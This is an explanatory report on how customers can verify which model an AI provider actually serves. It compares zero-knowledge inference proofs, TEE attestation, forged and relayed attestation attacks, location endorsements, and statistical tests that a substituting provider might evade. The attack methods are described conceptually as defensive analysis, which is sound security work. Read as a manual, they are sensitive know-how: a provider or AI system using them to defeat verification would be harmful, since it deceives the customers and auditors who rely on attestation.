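Most of the 111 tokens the model processes each second may belong to the prompt. Solberg explains that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one output token, the top-scoring one after the 1,024-token window. A batch of 24 therefore verifies 24 output tokens in almost four minutes, or about one every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the model's top choice.

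FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, so at ordinary temperatures it can't show that the provider drew the tokens fairly. If the provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter text. And 1,024 tokens is about 750 English words, too few for the law firm's contract.

Sable covers all the generated tokens, up to 16,384, along with the sampling and the stopping rule. But its proofs are 6 to 27 times larger than FlashProve's and don't hide the weights. Solberg has an interest in this comparison because he works for MoonMath.ai, which built Sable, but FlashProve's code is public, so others can check the description.

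### The served model and the proved model

Proof systems need exact arithmetic, while ordinary serving software rounds differently depending on the batch and the hardware. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with an integer-only version. On two sets of Wikipedia text, FlashProve's version gave a different top-scoring token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5, the figure was 13.7%.

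A provider can't easily serve the usual model and prove the integer one afterwards. If the two models' outputs differed independently at 6.8% of token positions, a 100-token answer would match completely less than once in 1,000 times. A looser matching standard would let more honest answers pass, but would also make cheating easier. *FlashProve-Next* gives this mismatch as its main objection to full proofs. It proposes proving random samples of the ordinary computation instead, although at its default settings a provider could skip almost half of the work on every response and still pass.

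The other solution is to serve the integer model itself, but customers would then need to know how good it is. Solberg tested integer versions of two Qwen3 models on general knowledge and school mathematics, and both scored within 1.7 percentage points of the 16-bit originals. Anthropic ran no such benchmarks for FlashProve, so the effect on the quality of Maverick's answers is unknown.

### What "70 to 95 times" means

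*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at about 72 times per GPU across runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline is an 8-bit copy of Maverick served with vLLM on eight H100s. A busy server uses less GPU time per request, so the same proof has a higher relative overhead.

*FlashProve-Next* reports almost the same range, 71 to 93, and specifies that the baseline is prefill, the single pass in which a model reads its prompt. Prefill takes much less GPU time per token than writing an answer, so the overhead would be lower if measured against requests with long answers.

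Sable's overhead depends heavily on the baseline. Its proof for 4,096 tokens, 16 of them generated, takes 92.5 seconds. That is 50 times as long as running the model on Solberg's own integer software, about 90 times as long as running it on SGLang, a fast serving program, and about 200 times as long as SGLang takes for prefill alone. For one of the Qwen3 models, the proof takes only 17 times as long as Solberg's software, largely because that software is slow at generating text with that model.

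At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price Solberg assumes for a different GPU, a FlashProve proof in a full batch would cost about 0.6 cents, not counting processor cores and memory. A law firm might pay that for an important answer. But a provider that proved every request would need dozens of extra GPUs for each one it uses for serving, and proving one random request in 100 would still nearly double its GPU use.

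### Trusting the proof software

FlashProve replaces trust in a chip maker with trust in mathematics and in the program that checks the proofs. Its developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound, accepts honest proofs and hides the weights. Claude helped build the system, and Constantin says the team wanted machine-checked guarantees because Claude's design choices can be hard to audit.

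The system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and the code that runs. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that all three match, so somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but an attacker might still be able to design a proof on which they disagree.

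None of the software that generates the proofs has been formally verified. This matters less for soundness, because a correct verifier would reject a false proof even if faulty software produced it. But a bug could still leak the weights or prevent an honest provider from proving its answers. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

### Which weights, and who read the prompt

A valid proof connects an answer to a commitment, but the provider decides what to commit to. It could commit to a small model, advertise a large one, and produce a valid proof for every answer. As with Tinfoil's root hash, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from an open model's published weights, but customers of a closed model need someone they trust to confirm which weights a commitment covers. An outside evaluator could at least test the model behind a commitment, and customers could then check that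 their own answers come from that model. They also need to check that the provider gives everyone the same commitment.

A proof also does not limit who reads the prompt. "Zero knowledge" here means that the proof hides the model's weights. The provider still processes the text unencrypted, and a gateway may read it too. Because FlashProve generates its proofs after the answers, the provider must keep each prompt and answer until the proof is finished, which conflicts with a strict promise of zero data retention.

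## Does a valid attestation identify the model?

People who build on trusted hardware disagree about how much a valid attestation report shows. According to Ansari, when a model runs in a TEE, an outsider can confirm that a given output came from that model. But AntSeed's *Verify a Seller's TEE*, a guide to a network where buyers pay independent sellers for access to models, states, "Attestation proves the environment, not the model."

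Each view is right about some systems. A report on its own shows that a genuine chip started software with a certain measurement. The user wants to know something about an answer y, namely that the advertised weights W produced it from the full prompt x under the requested settings s. To get from the report to that conclusion, the user needs four more facts:

- The measured software could only have used W.
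- Nothing outside the measurement changed s.
- The GPU that did the arithmetic was one that the measured software had checked.
- The user received x's answer exactly as the measured software produced it.

The chip doesn't check any of these. They hold only if developers wrote software that enforces them, and a client program can accept a report without looking for the evidence.

For example, AntSeed's *Don't Trust the TEE Label* explains that a seller passes AntSeed's check by showing that it has a genuine Intel TDX machine with acceptable security patches, and that the machine belongs to the seller's identity on the network. The check can also report whether the software matches a list the buyer approves, but unless the buyer requires a match, a seller can pass while running any software, with any model.

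### From measured software to a particular answer

Serving software usually loads the weights after start-up, so Tinfoil includes a hash of them in the measurement. Another remedy is to keep measuring while the machine runs. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a part of the Linux kernel that hashes files as programs open them, logs each hash, and adds it to a register that software can extend but not rewrite. The user checks the log against the signed register, then looks for the hash of the advertised weights. This works only for files that the kernel's logging policy covers, and a report can't include files opened after it is made.

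A server can also change its weights while it is running. SGLang, the serving program the provider NEAR AI uses inside its TEEs, accepts weight updates through an administrative route that operators are supposed to protect with a password. Miller found that NEAR AI's settings did not include one. In November 2026 an attacker used a bug in another program to reach one of the administrative routes and run malicious code. The start-up measurement could not have revealed this, because the unprotected route was part of the software that the measurement identified.

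Settings are easier to overlook than weights. The temperature, the system prompt, the number format and the maximum prompt length all affect the answer, and the software may read them from a file that nobody measured. Suppose the law firm's provider changes one line in that file so that the software keeps only the first 4,000 tokens of each prompt. The model would then answer questions about a long contract using only its first few pages, even though the weights were the advertised ones and every signature was valid.

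Designers can prevent this by measuring the settings too. Imamura describes an existing system that does this for containers, which are packaged programs. Before start-up, the machine's operator puts the hash of a policy file into a special field of the attestation report. The policy lists the hashes of the containers that may run, and software inside the TEE refuses all others. The user has to check that the measurement belongs to software that enforces policies, that the policy's hash is in the report, and that the policy allows only the expected container. If the user omits the second check, the operator can substitute a more permissive policy without changing the measurement.

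An unprotected GPU can expose the prompt and also let an operator swap the model. An operator who can write to the GPU's memory could wait until the processor has verified the right weights, then overwrite them with another model's. Chutes' *i built an open source tee stack for confidential gpu compute* warns that some services leave the GPU unprotected, although Chutes sells a competing service.

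The usual solution is for the measured software to check the GPU's report itself. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) describes extending this into a chain in which each verified machine verifies the next. If one check is faulty, the verifications after it can't be trusted, but the user's program will still show a pass.

### Signed answers

Even if all of this works, a company could run the approved model in a TEE, show the attestation report to anyone who asks, and answer customers from a different machine. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) compares this to keeping a second set of books. It proposes signing each answer with a key that exists only inside the TEE, so that a model running elsewhere can't produce the signature.

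The attestation report vouches for the matching public key, as it does for the encryption key. A useful receipt would then contain

Sign(k, H(x) ‖ H(y) ‖ H(W)),

where k is the private key and H(x), H(y) and H(W) are the hashes of the prompt, the answer and the weights. Leaving out H(x) would let a provider attach a genuine receipt for one prompt to the answer to another. Leaving out H(W) is safe only if the measurement already fixes the weights.

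Phala issues similar receipts. Its attestation report includes a digest of the service's public keys, and each receipt cites that digest, so a customer can trace the receipt back to the hardware. AntSeed doesn't yet sign responses this way. Its check determines where a buyer's requests go, and the buyer's software relies on the result for the next few minutes. AntSeed calls signing each response its next milestone and says a reference implementation is running.

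If a user's encrypted connection ends inside the TEE, the user gets much of the same assurance without a receipt, because nobody outside can alter the reply unnoticed. Unlike with a receipt, though, the user can't prove to anyone else where the reply came from, because both ends hold the same encryption keys and the user could have written it.

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* also describes how a firm could get around signing. The firm could run the attested model, let it sign its answers, and then rewrite them before they reach the customer. A customer would detect the change by checking the signature against the exact text on the screen, but can't do this if their app discards the signatures. A regulator who sees only the firm's signed records wouldn't detect it either.

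### Six audited systems

Daniel Kang's research group found failures of this sort in working systems when it audited six TEE-based services and designs for *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*. The audit identified nine recurring classes of failure, according to Kang's *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (2026). In some cases, verification passed even though the model didn't match the one the user had approved. In others, it passed even though nothing had checked the generation settings, or even though there was no evidence that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same inference.

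The last of these failures could let a provider show genuine reports from a processor in one machine and a GPU in another, while a third machine generates the answer.

Kang's account of the audit doesn't name the six systems, give the number affected by each failure, or include their makers' replies. It supports the conclusion that designers of different systems make similar mistakes, but it doesn't support a judgement about any particular provider or show that any provider used one of these gaps to substitute a model. Kang's group develops software meant to close such gaps, so it has a stake in the problem, but the three examples are specific enough for other auditors to look for them.

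### The audit of WhatsApp

WhatsApp's Private Processing uses AI to summarise messages without letting WhatsApp's owner, Meta, read them. It runs on AMD SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. The security company Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published in April 2026, describes four of the findings at length.

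One vulnerability involved configuration files that Meta's system loaded after taking its measurement. The files set environment variables, named settings that programs read when they start. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra library before its own. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to load a harmful library, and the attestation would still have been valid. Trail of Bits gives the example of code that sends every message to a secret server, but the code could also have answered with a different model. Meta now limits the variables to safe characters and rejects dangerous ones such as LD_PRELOAD.

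The measurement also omitted the ACPI tables, in which the hypervisor describes the machine's hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have listed fake devices with permission to read and write any part of memory. The protected virtual machine would have accepted the list and given the attacker access to its memory. Meta wrote a new bootloader that verifies signatures on the tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement.

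The other two problems were in how the client verified reports. The client checked that the chip's firmware was recent enough to include AMD's security fixes, but it relied on the version number in the report, which compromised old firmware could falsify. It now takes the number from AMD's signed certificate, which the firmware can't forge.

Reports were also reusable because they contained no nonce or timestamp. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could copy its report and connection keys and use them to run a fake server for every new client. Without this flaw, stealing the keys to one connection would have exposed only that connection. Meta fixed the flaw by adding a nonce from the client's side of each connection. Trail of Bits recommends a value derived from the whole exchange that opens the connection. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol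 may have fundamental flaw* listed Private Processing among the systems exposed to a different attack, which relays a fresh report from a genuine machine.

Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were low-severity or informational. The full audit report includes Meta's reasons.

### Are these faults repairable?

Trail of Bits calls its findings "implementation and deployment gaps" rather than flaws in TEEs as such, and concludes that TEEs can support private AI features if developers are rigorous about details. Meta's fixes support this view, since they took ordinary engineering, such as an extra check or a new bootloader, and no new kind of chip. Kang's three examples also have known remedies: measuring a hash of the weights, measuring the settings, and tying the two chips' reports to one session.

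But a user can't tell from a valid report whether such a gap exists. WhatsApp's reports would have looked equally valid before and after the environment variable fixes. Only the measurement would have changed, and only someone who had read the code could interpret it. Trail of Bits expects other TEE deployments to repeat these mistakes. Whether a report identifies the model therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has examined the software behind it.

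That examination is often limited. Miller reports that dstack, the software underlying NEAR AI's and Phala's services, had one professional audit, in 2025, and that the rest of the two companies' TEE software has had none. Volunteers do most of the reviewing. They retrieve the attestation evidence and look for ways the machine's operator could change what runs without changing the report. One company, teemoon, has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July 2026. In August it noted that SGLang's control routes needed no password, but it missed both flaws that the attacker combined in November. Trail of Bits recommends more testing of what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input, and says such testing would have caught many of the problems at WhatsApp.

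An audit of source code is useful only if the audited code is the code that runs. Outsiders can check this if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always compiles to the same file. This is hard to achieve because compilers and packaging tools often insert details such as the build time. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

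Public logs address a different risk, that a provider shows auditors one version and runs another for selected customers. Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute to such a log, and its devices won't connect to a server whose measurement isn't there, as the security blog Unmitigated Risk describes. Apple could still log a harmful build, but researchers could find it in the permanent public record.

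Kang's group is trying to replace some of the auditing with mathematical proof. Its Verity system runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on software the group formally verified. The proofs show that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model. This rules out, for example, a bug that lets data left in memory from one user's medical question affect the next user's answer. The result is close to the guarantee users want, but it covers only a model with 0.6 billion weights and software written to be verified.

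The group's other system, Bastion, takes an existing program, llama2.c, and proves that the program can't create or change files and can send its output only to one designated place. The proof holds for any weights that fit the layout of Llama-2-7B, so it protects the prompt regardless of which model is running but gives no evidence of which one it is.

### When the code is secret

Reproducible builds don't help if the provider keeps its source code and programs private, as Cohere did when it launched attestation for Model Vault. The provider then has to tell users which measurement to expect. Imamura points out that a user can confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE", and traces this objection to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble.

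Imamura's proposal, from October 2026, attests tested properties of the secret code. It adds two programs that run in TEEs of their own, and anyone can inspect both. The builder takes the secret source code S and build settings C, compiles them into a program B, and issues a signed statement containing

(H(S), H(C), m_B),

where m_B is the measurement that B will have when it runs. The auditor takes the same source code and build settings, runs a set of tests on them, and signs

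(H(S), H(C), H(A), tests, verdict),

where A is any private supporting material, such as a formal proof. The user checks that H(S) and H(C) are the same in both statements and that m_B matches the measurement of the service. If they agree, the running program came from source code that received that verdict, although the user never sees the code.

The value of the verdict depends on the test. If the auditor runs the program on random inputs, a good verdict means only that nothing failed during that run. If the auditor checks a formal proof, the verdict establishes only the properties the developer chose to specify. The developer can also run many audits and publish the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that customers decide in advance which tests they require. A malicious compiler inside the builder would defeat the scheme.

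The prototype runs Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for common security mistakes, inside an Intel SGX enclave. This shows that the auditing step is feasible, but showing that serving software never switches models would take a far more capable test than Bandit. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) suggests that a public language model could read the private code during attestation and look for anything that violates the user's requirements. The paper calls the result a "soft guarantee", which is accurate because the language model can miss a well-hidden backdoor.

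### When the weights are secret

A hash of secret weights can show that the model hasn't changed, but not that it is the advertised one, because outsiders have no published weights to compare the hash with. How much this matters depends on who runs the server. If a cloud company hosts another developer's closed model, the developer can publish the correct hash, and the cloud company can't substitute a smaller model without changing the hash. The customer still has to trust the developer that the hash belongs to the advertised model, but doesn't have to trust the host. If the developer serves the model itself, a published hash only lets customers check that the developer hasn't switched models since publishing it.

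Imamura's method also works on weights. There is nothing to compile, so the auditor examines the file directly, with a narrower choice of tests. It could count the weights, for instance, and certify that a model advertised as having 70 billion really has that many. But a count is easy to fool. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows how a provider can hide a small model inside a large one by filling the extra space with weights that do no useful work. In the simplest case, a matrix A with n rows and n columns becomes

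A′ = [A 0; 0 0],

which has 2n rows and 2n columns and so contains four times as many numbers. Given the input (v, 0), it returns (Av, 0), the same result as before with zeros added. The provider can skip the zeros and pay only for the small model. The paper directs this attack at cryptographic proofs, where the padded model still produces valid proofs for the larger declared size. The same file would have a perfectly stable hash in a TEE.

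Testing what a model can do is more informative than counting its weights, because padding a small model with extra weights doesn't make it more capable. An attested benchmark like the one Schnabl and colleagues designed ties a score to the model's hash, whatever the model is called. But the hash changes whenever the model is updated or its precision changes, so a developer that updates its model every week would need a new evaluation every week.

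A constant hash also makes outside tests more useful. AntSeed probes models with fingerprint questions, separately from attestation. On an ordinary server, such a test covers only the answers it collected. If attested software can load only weights with one particular hash, a successful test also applies to every later answer from that software while the hash stays the same.

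## Can an attestation be forged or relayed?

Even well-designed software can link an answer to a model only if the attestation report is genuine and comes from the machine that received the prompt. Supporters of attestation say users can rely on both conditions because the signing key never leaves the chip. Critics reply that the provider often owns the server and can physically open it.

A dishonest provider could forge a report by signing false statements with a stolen key, or relay a true report from another machine. A better connection protocol can prevent relaying, but no software update can protect current server chips against the physical attacks that make forgery possible.

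### Stealing the signing key

When a TEE on a current server processor encrypts its memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who records the traffic between the processor and the memory can therefore recognise repeated values and, in some cases, work out a secret. Intel's older SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with up to a terabyte on servers. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the change as chip makers trading resistance to physical attacks for very low overhead.

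In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker could exploit this with equipment built from secondhand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning Intel considered it fully patched. With that key, they could sign a report describing any software they liked, on any computer. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel, but a server's owner already has that.

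One demonstration used a setup similar to a hosted model service. The researchers targeted dstack, which Phala and NEAR AI use, and ran a chat interface for a language model with no TEE protection. The service still passed NVIDIA's attestation because they presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer, so they didn't need to steal a key from NVIDIA. The forged Intel report made it look as if the software that should have checked the GPU was running, when it wasn't.

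The law firm's drafting program could not detect such an attack. A forger can copy the expected measurement, including the root hash of the advertised weights, and add their own encryption key. The provider could then read the contract and answer with any model.

Several other attacks appeared in 2025 and 2026. The times and the cost of WireTap in the table come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs.

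| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | physical access, under $1,000, under 45 minutes | forged reports for Intel SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | physical access and a custom device | read and changed memory protected by SGX, also with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | physical access, control of the kernel, under $1,000, about 15 minutes | forged reports for Intel SGX and TDX with current DDR5 memory |
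| Fabricked (April 2026) | control of the host's software | read and changed memory protected by AMD SEV-SNP, and forged its reports |
| Attack on AMD's Milan processors (May 2026) | software only | extracted the secret behind a chip's signing keys |

Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's newer Zen 5 processors, extracting signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This breaches the virtual machine's privacy but doesn't forge AMD's attestation.

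The two attacks from 2026 undermined AMD's attestation without any equipment. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that a malicious host could interfere with how an AMD processor sets up its memory during start-up. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack, Fabricked, worked every time.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the attack on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. AMD chips calculate their report-signing key from a secret seed and the firmware version. Anyone with the seed could therefore calculate the key for a newer, patched version, so a report showing up-to-date firmware would no longer be good evidence that the chip is safe.

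### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the physical attacks work, but say that TEEs on servers were never meant to stop someone with physical access to the machine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) notes that it published these limits in 2021 and advises users to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. An optional integrity feature on Intel's newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. However, Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that microcode, the updatable code inside a processor, can't fix the memory encryption itself.

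This reply does not apply to Fabricked, because that attack comes from a malicious host, which SEV-SNP is supposed to protect a virtual machine against. The reply is reasonable for the physical attacks in some settings but not in others.

This reply is most convincing when a model provider rents machines from a large cloud company. The provider may want to save money by substituting a cheaper model, but it has no physical access to the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. Attaching a device to a running server there would take several people, any of whom could reveal the plan. The post identifies quieter methods as a greater concern, such as a secret government order to the operator, which guards can't prevent. The reply is also weaker when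 the cloud company serves the model itself, because the guards then work for the company the user wants to check.

A provider that rents a small server from a hosting company would need the company's staff to open the case and attach the device, while one that puts its own server in a rented rack could do this itself. Users can't tell these cases apart. According to the post, a report from a TDX server at OVH, a European hosting company, looks the same as one from a server in an attacker's garage.

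In an anonymous marketplace, the reply amounts to admitting that the protection doesn't work. The seller owns the machine, profits from cheating, and has no contract that a buyer could enforce. The only obstacles are the cost, about $1,000, and the need for some skill. One stolen key can sign reports for many computers. A check like AntSeed's default would not exclude such a seller.

WireTap recommends against letting anyone join a network as a trusted machine. According to the post, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterwards.

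### A true report from the wrong machine

An attacker can relay an attestation without the chip's signing key. Suppose the attacker sits between the law firm and a genuine TEE. The attacker opens a connection to the TEE, gets a fresh report that includes the firm's nonce, and passes it to the firm. The signature and measurement are correct, but the firm's connection ends at the attacker's machine.

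Services try to prevent this by tying the report to the connection. Web connections use a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS), which begins with a handshake, a short exchange of messages in which both sides agree on encryption keys. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report, often during the handshake. The report contains a value meant to show which connection it belongs to.

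*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven such values: two kinds of nonce from the client, the server's public key, a number that TLS derives early in the handshake, and three combinations of these. The group, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, modelled each version in ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, and found that none of the seven prevented relaying. They told the first vendor in October 2025 and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the TLS standard, in January 2026. The press covered the work that July.

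Sardar and colleagues distinguish relaying from diversion, in which an attacker steers the client to a different machine that runs identical software and has a valid report of its own. They started from a version of the protocol that already prevented diversion and found that relaying was still possible. Sakurai (2026) says in *TEE Anchor* that diversion is dangerous only if the attacker can physically attack the other machine.

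The headlines left out that a relay usually requires the attacker to obtain the server's temporary TLS key. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry for this flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, says the attacker must first extract this key, possibly through physical access, side channels or transient execution attacks, which exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time. Sardar and colleagues add that an attacker might guess a key if the server generated it from poor random numbers. They point to a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success, although they don't claim that it has exposed any particular service.

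Someone who can steal the TLS key with a memory device could probably steal Intel's attestation key in the same way, so relaying adds little to what a machine's owner could already do. Relaying matters more for an outsider who extracts only the TLS key.

The flaw affected several products:

- The NVD entry covers Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs, from version 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic announce a redesign that they say fixes it. Cocos AI published two more advisories in August 2026, both rated critical, for other faults in its attested connections.
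- Privasys, which makes software for TEEs, acknowledged the flaw in July and moved to attestation after the handshake in September.
- The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its example implementation in July.
- In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as vulnerable.

The nonce that Meta added after the Trail of Bits audit doesn't prevent relaying, because an attacker can pass the nonce to a genuine TEE and get a new attestation report. Meta's updated design combines a nonce with the server's public key, and that combination is one of the seven versions that failed.

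Sardar and colleagues compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They give the relay flaw a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and TEE.fail "None". But TEE.fail has no score because the chip makers treat physical attacks as out of scope, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack does more damage. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the flaw is in one way of tying reports to connections, not in confidential computing as a whole. Anjuna sells a competing design, but it is right about the scope of the flaw.

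A relay can be prevented by tying the report to a secret that only the two ends of one connection share. In the TLS handshake, the client chooses a secret number x and the server chooses y. They send each other gˣ and gʸ, from which both can calculate

s = gˣʸ.

An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the TEE, each with a different s, so a report tied to the TEE's s doesn't match the client's. Sardar and colleagues suspect that attestation during the handshake can never be tied securely to the keys that protect the user's data, so they recommend attesting right after it.

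*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a method that needs no changes to the server's application. The method puts a hash of gʸ in the report, and the client checks it against the value from its own handshake. But anyone on the network can see gʸ, and Sardar and colleagues argue that only a shared secret is enough.

### Evidence of where a machine stands

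An attestation report identifies the processor and the software but not the building they are in, as Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap*. If physical attacks work only on machines the attacker can reach, a user would be safer knowing that the machine is in a guarded data centre. Several proposals add evidence of the machine's location. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Flashbots, a company that runs TEE services for the Ethereum blockchain, calls the general idea "proof of cloud".

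Intel's version is Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). The data-centre operator keeps an inventory of its processors and signs a statement that the machine with a given identification number belongs to it. The same number appears in the certificate that comes with the machine's attestation report, so the user's program can compare the two. This also works against reports forged with a key stolen from a machine in a garage, because the key's certificate is for that machine, whose number no trusted operator has endorsed. Sakurai reports that Intel now ships POE with its attestation software, but POE covers only Intel's processors.

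Sakurai's own design, TEE Anchor, does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm, and lets any organisation endorse its machines. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The Arm tests used an emulator because no suitable hardware was available.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which Flashbots helped to develop, collects more evidence. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what software a server has started, or a software equivalent that the cloud company runs. The procedure has four steps:

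1. The server starts, and the TPM records measurements of its software.
2. The TPM creates a signing key. On a machine that a customer runs without the cloud's own software, the key works only if the server has started the approved software. The operator's certificate links the key to its data centre.
3. The TEE includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its own attestation report.
4. The user sends nonces to both, checks both signatures, and compares the measurements that the two reports have in common.

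DCEA can detect an attacker who combines a TEE in a garage with a TPM in Google's data centre, because the hash or the measurements won't match. It can also detect a modified hypervisor, which POE can't. But DCEA needs access to the TPM, which not all cloud companies offer, and getting the TPM's signature takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, is building a shared register for operators that can't or won't sign endorsements. Members verify in person that a particular hosting company controls a processor, and a majority must approve each entry. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that only these inspections were in operation. The alliance had also planned checks based on DCEA and continuous monitoring.

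This evidence doesn't prevent a relay if the attacker has a TLS key from an endorsed machine, because the report and the endorsement would both be genuine. Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor helps because stealing the key requires physical access, but that argument leaves out the side-channel and transient execution attacks that NVD lists.

All these proposals also require users to trust the data-centre operator again. Flashbots argues that users of TEEs in the cloud were already trusting the operator not to attack the hardware, and that a signature at least tells them who the operator is. This is a fair defence, but relying on the operator still weakens the original promise that nobody would need to trust the machine's owner. The operator also has to keep its records accurate. If someone steals an endorsed machine, it can keep producing valid evidence until the endorsement expires or the operator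 withdraws it. A dishonest operator could also move the machine elsewhere without disclosing it.

The value of an endorsement depends on who signs it. If a provider rents its servers from an independent cloud company, that company signs, and it has little to gain from substituting a model. If the provider owns the data centre, it is vouching for itself. An open marketplace that requires endorsements has to turn away sellers who run machines at home.

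Some researchers want to remove this dependence by building chips that resist physical attack. Instead of storing the signing key, one project would regenerate it from tiny variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. Developing the signing component alone is a four-year programme.

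## Can a provider cheat and still pass a statistical check?

A stolen chip key doesn't help a provider pass a statistical check, because the check doesn't rely on a chip's signature. To pass, a dishonest provider has to make its substitution too small or too rare to notice, or hide it from the auditor. Researchers disagree about how easy this is. In the revised version of their paper, Cai and colleagues call methods that use only software "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend TEEs instead. They found that TEEs slowed the model only modestly. Designers of newer tests think better questions and statistics can solve much of the problem.

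### The evidence against text tests

Cai and colleagues tested several ways to catch providers that were trying to avoid detection. They trained a classifier to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy, but it was right only about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Asking the model to identify itself also failed when the provider used a system prompt to control the answer. They also ran Gao, Liang and Guestrin's equality test on mixtures of genuine and substitute answers, and the test became less likely to detect the substitution as the substitute's share shrank.

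The April 2025 version of the paper states that log-probabilities offer stronger guarantees than text, and that the main problem is how few services return them. But the revised version, which appeared at NeurIPS later that year, concludes that nondeterminism on production servers defeats checks based on log-probabilities too.

The revised verdict is fair for an auditor who compares a service's log-probabilities with those of a reference copy on different hardware, but it is too broad for other uses. Chauvin and colleagues got useful results by comparing each service's log-probabilities with its own earlier ones.

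### How rare substitution escapes notice

Take again an auditor who asks for random numbers from 1 to 10. The genuine model answers 7 in 60% of cases and the substitute in 40%. If the provider substitutes on every request, about 95 answers from each side give the test 80% power. If it substitutes on only one request in five, the service's share of 7s is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%.

The gap is now 4 points instead of 20, and the auditor needs about 2,400 answers from each side. The approximate formula is

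n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two shares of 7s, and 7.85 reflects a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. Substituting on a fraction ε of requests multiplies the gap by ε, so n grows with 1/ε². The provider keeps a fifth of its savings, while the auditor needs 25 times as many answers.

The last column of the table shows how many random requests a checker would have to recompute for an 80% chance of catching at least one substitution, if the checker never made mistakes.

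| Share of requests substituted | Gap in the share of 7s | Answers needed from each side | Requests to recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 95 | 1 |
| 20% | 4 points | 2,400 | 8 |
| 10% | 2 points | 9,500 | 16 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 940,000 | 161 |

An outside auditor can get by with fewer answers than the third column lists by looking for answers that the genuine model almost never gives. If the substitute gives such an answer half the time and handles one request in five, one answer in ten will be of this kind, and 30 answers have a 96% chance of including at least one. The number of answers needed then grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

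*API-TAIL* applies this idea to ordinary text. The auditor runs each reply through the genuine weights and computes

z = S / √V.

Here S is the amount by which the surprise of the reply's tokens exceeds its expected value under the model, and V is the variance of that surprise. An honest provider may choose settings, such as a higher temperature, that shift the scores of all replies together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the replies that still have a z above 3. For short replies from one of the two models tested, a service failed if more than 7 of 200 replies had a z above 3.

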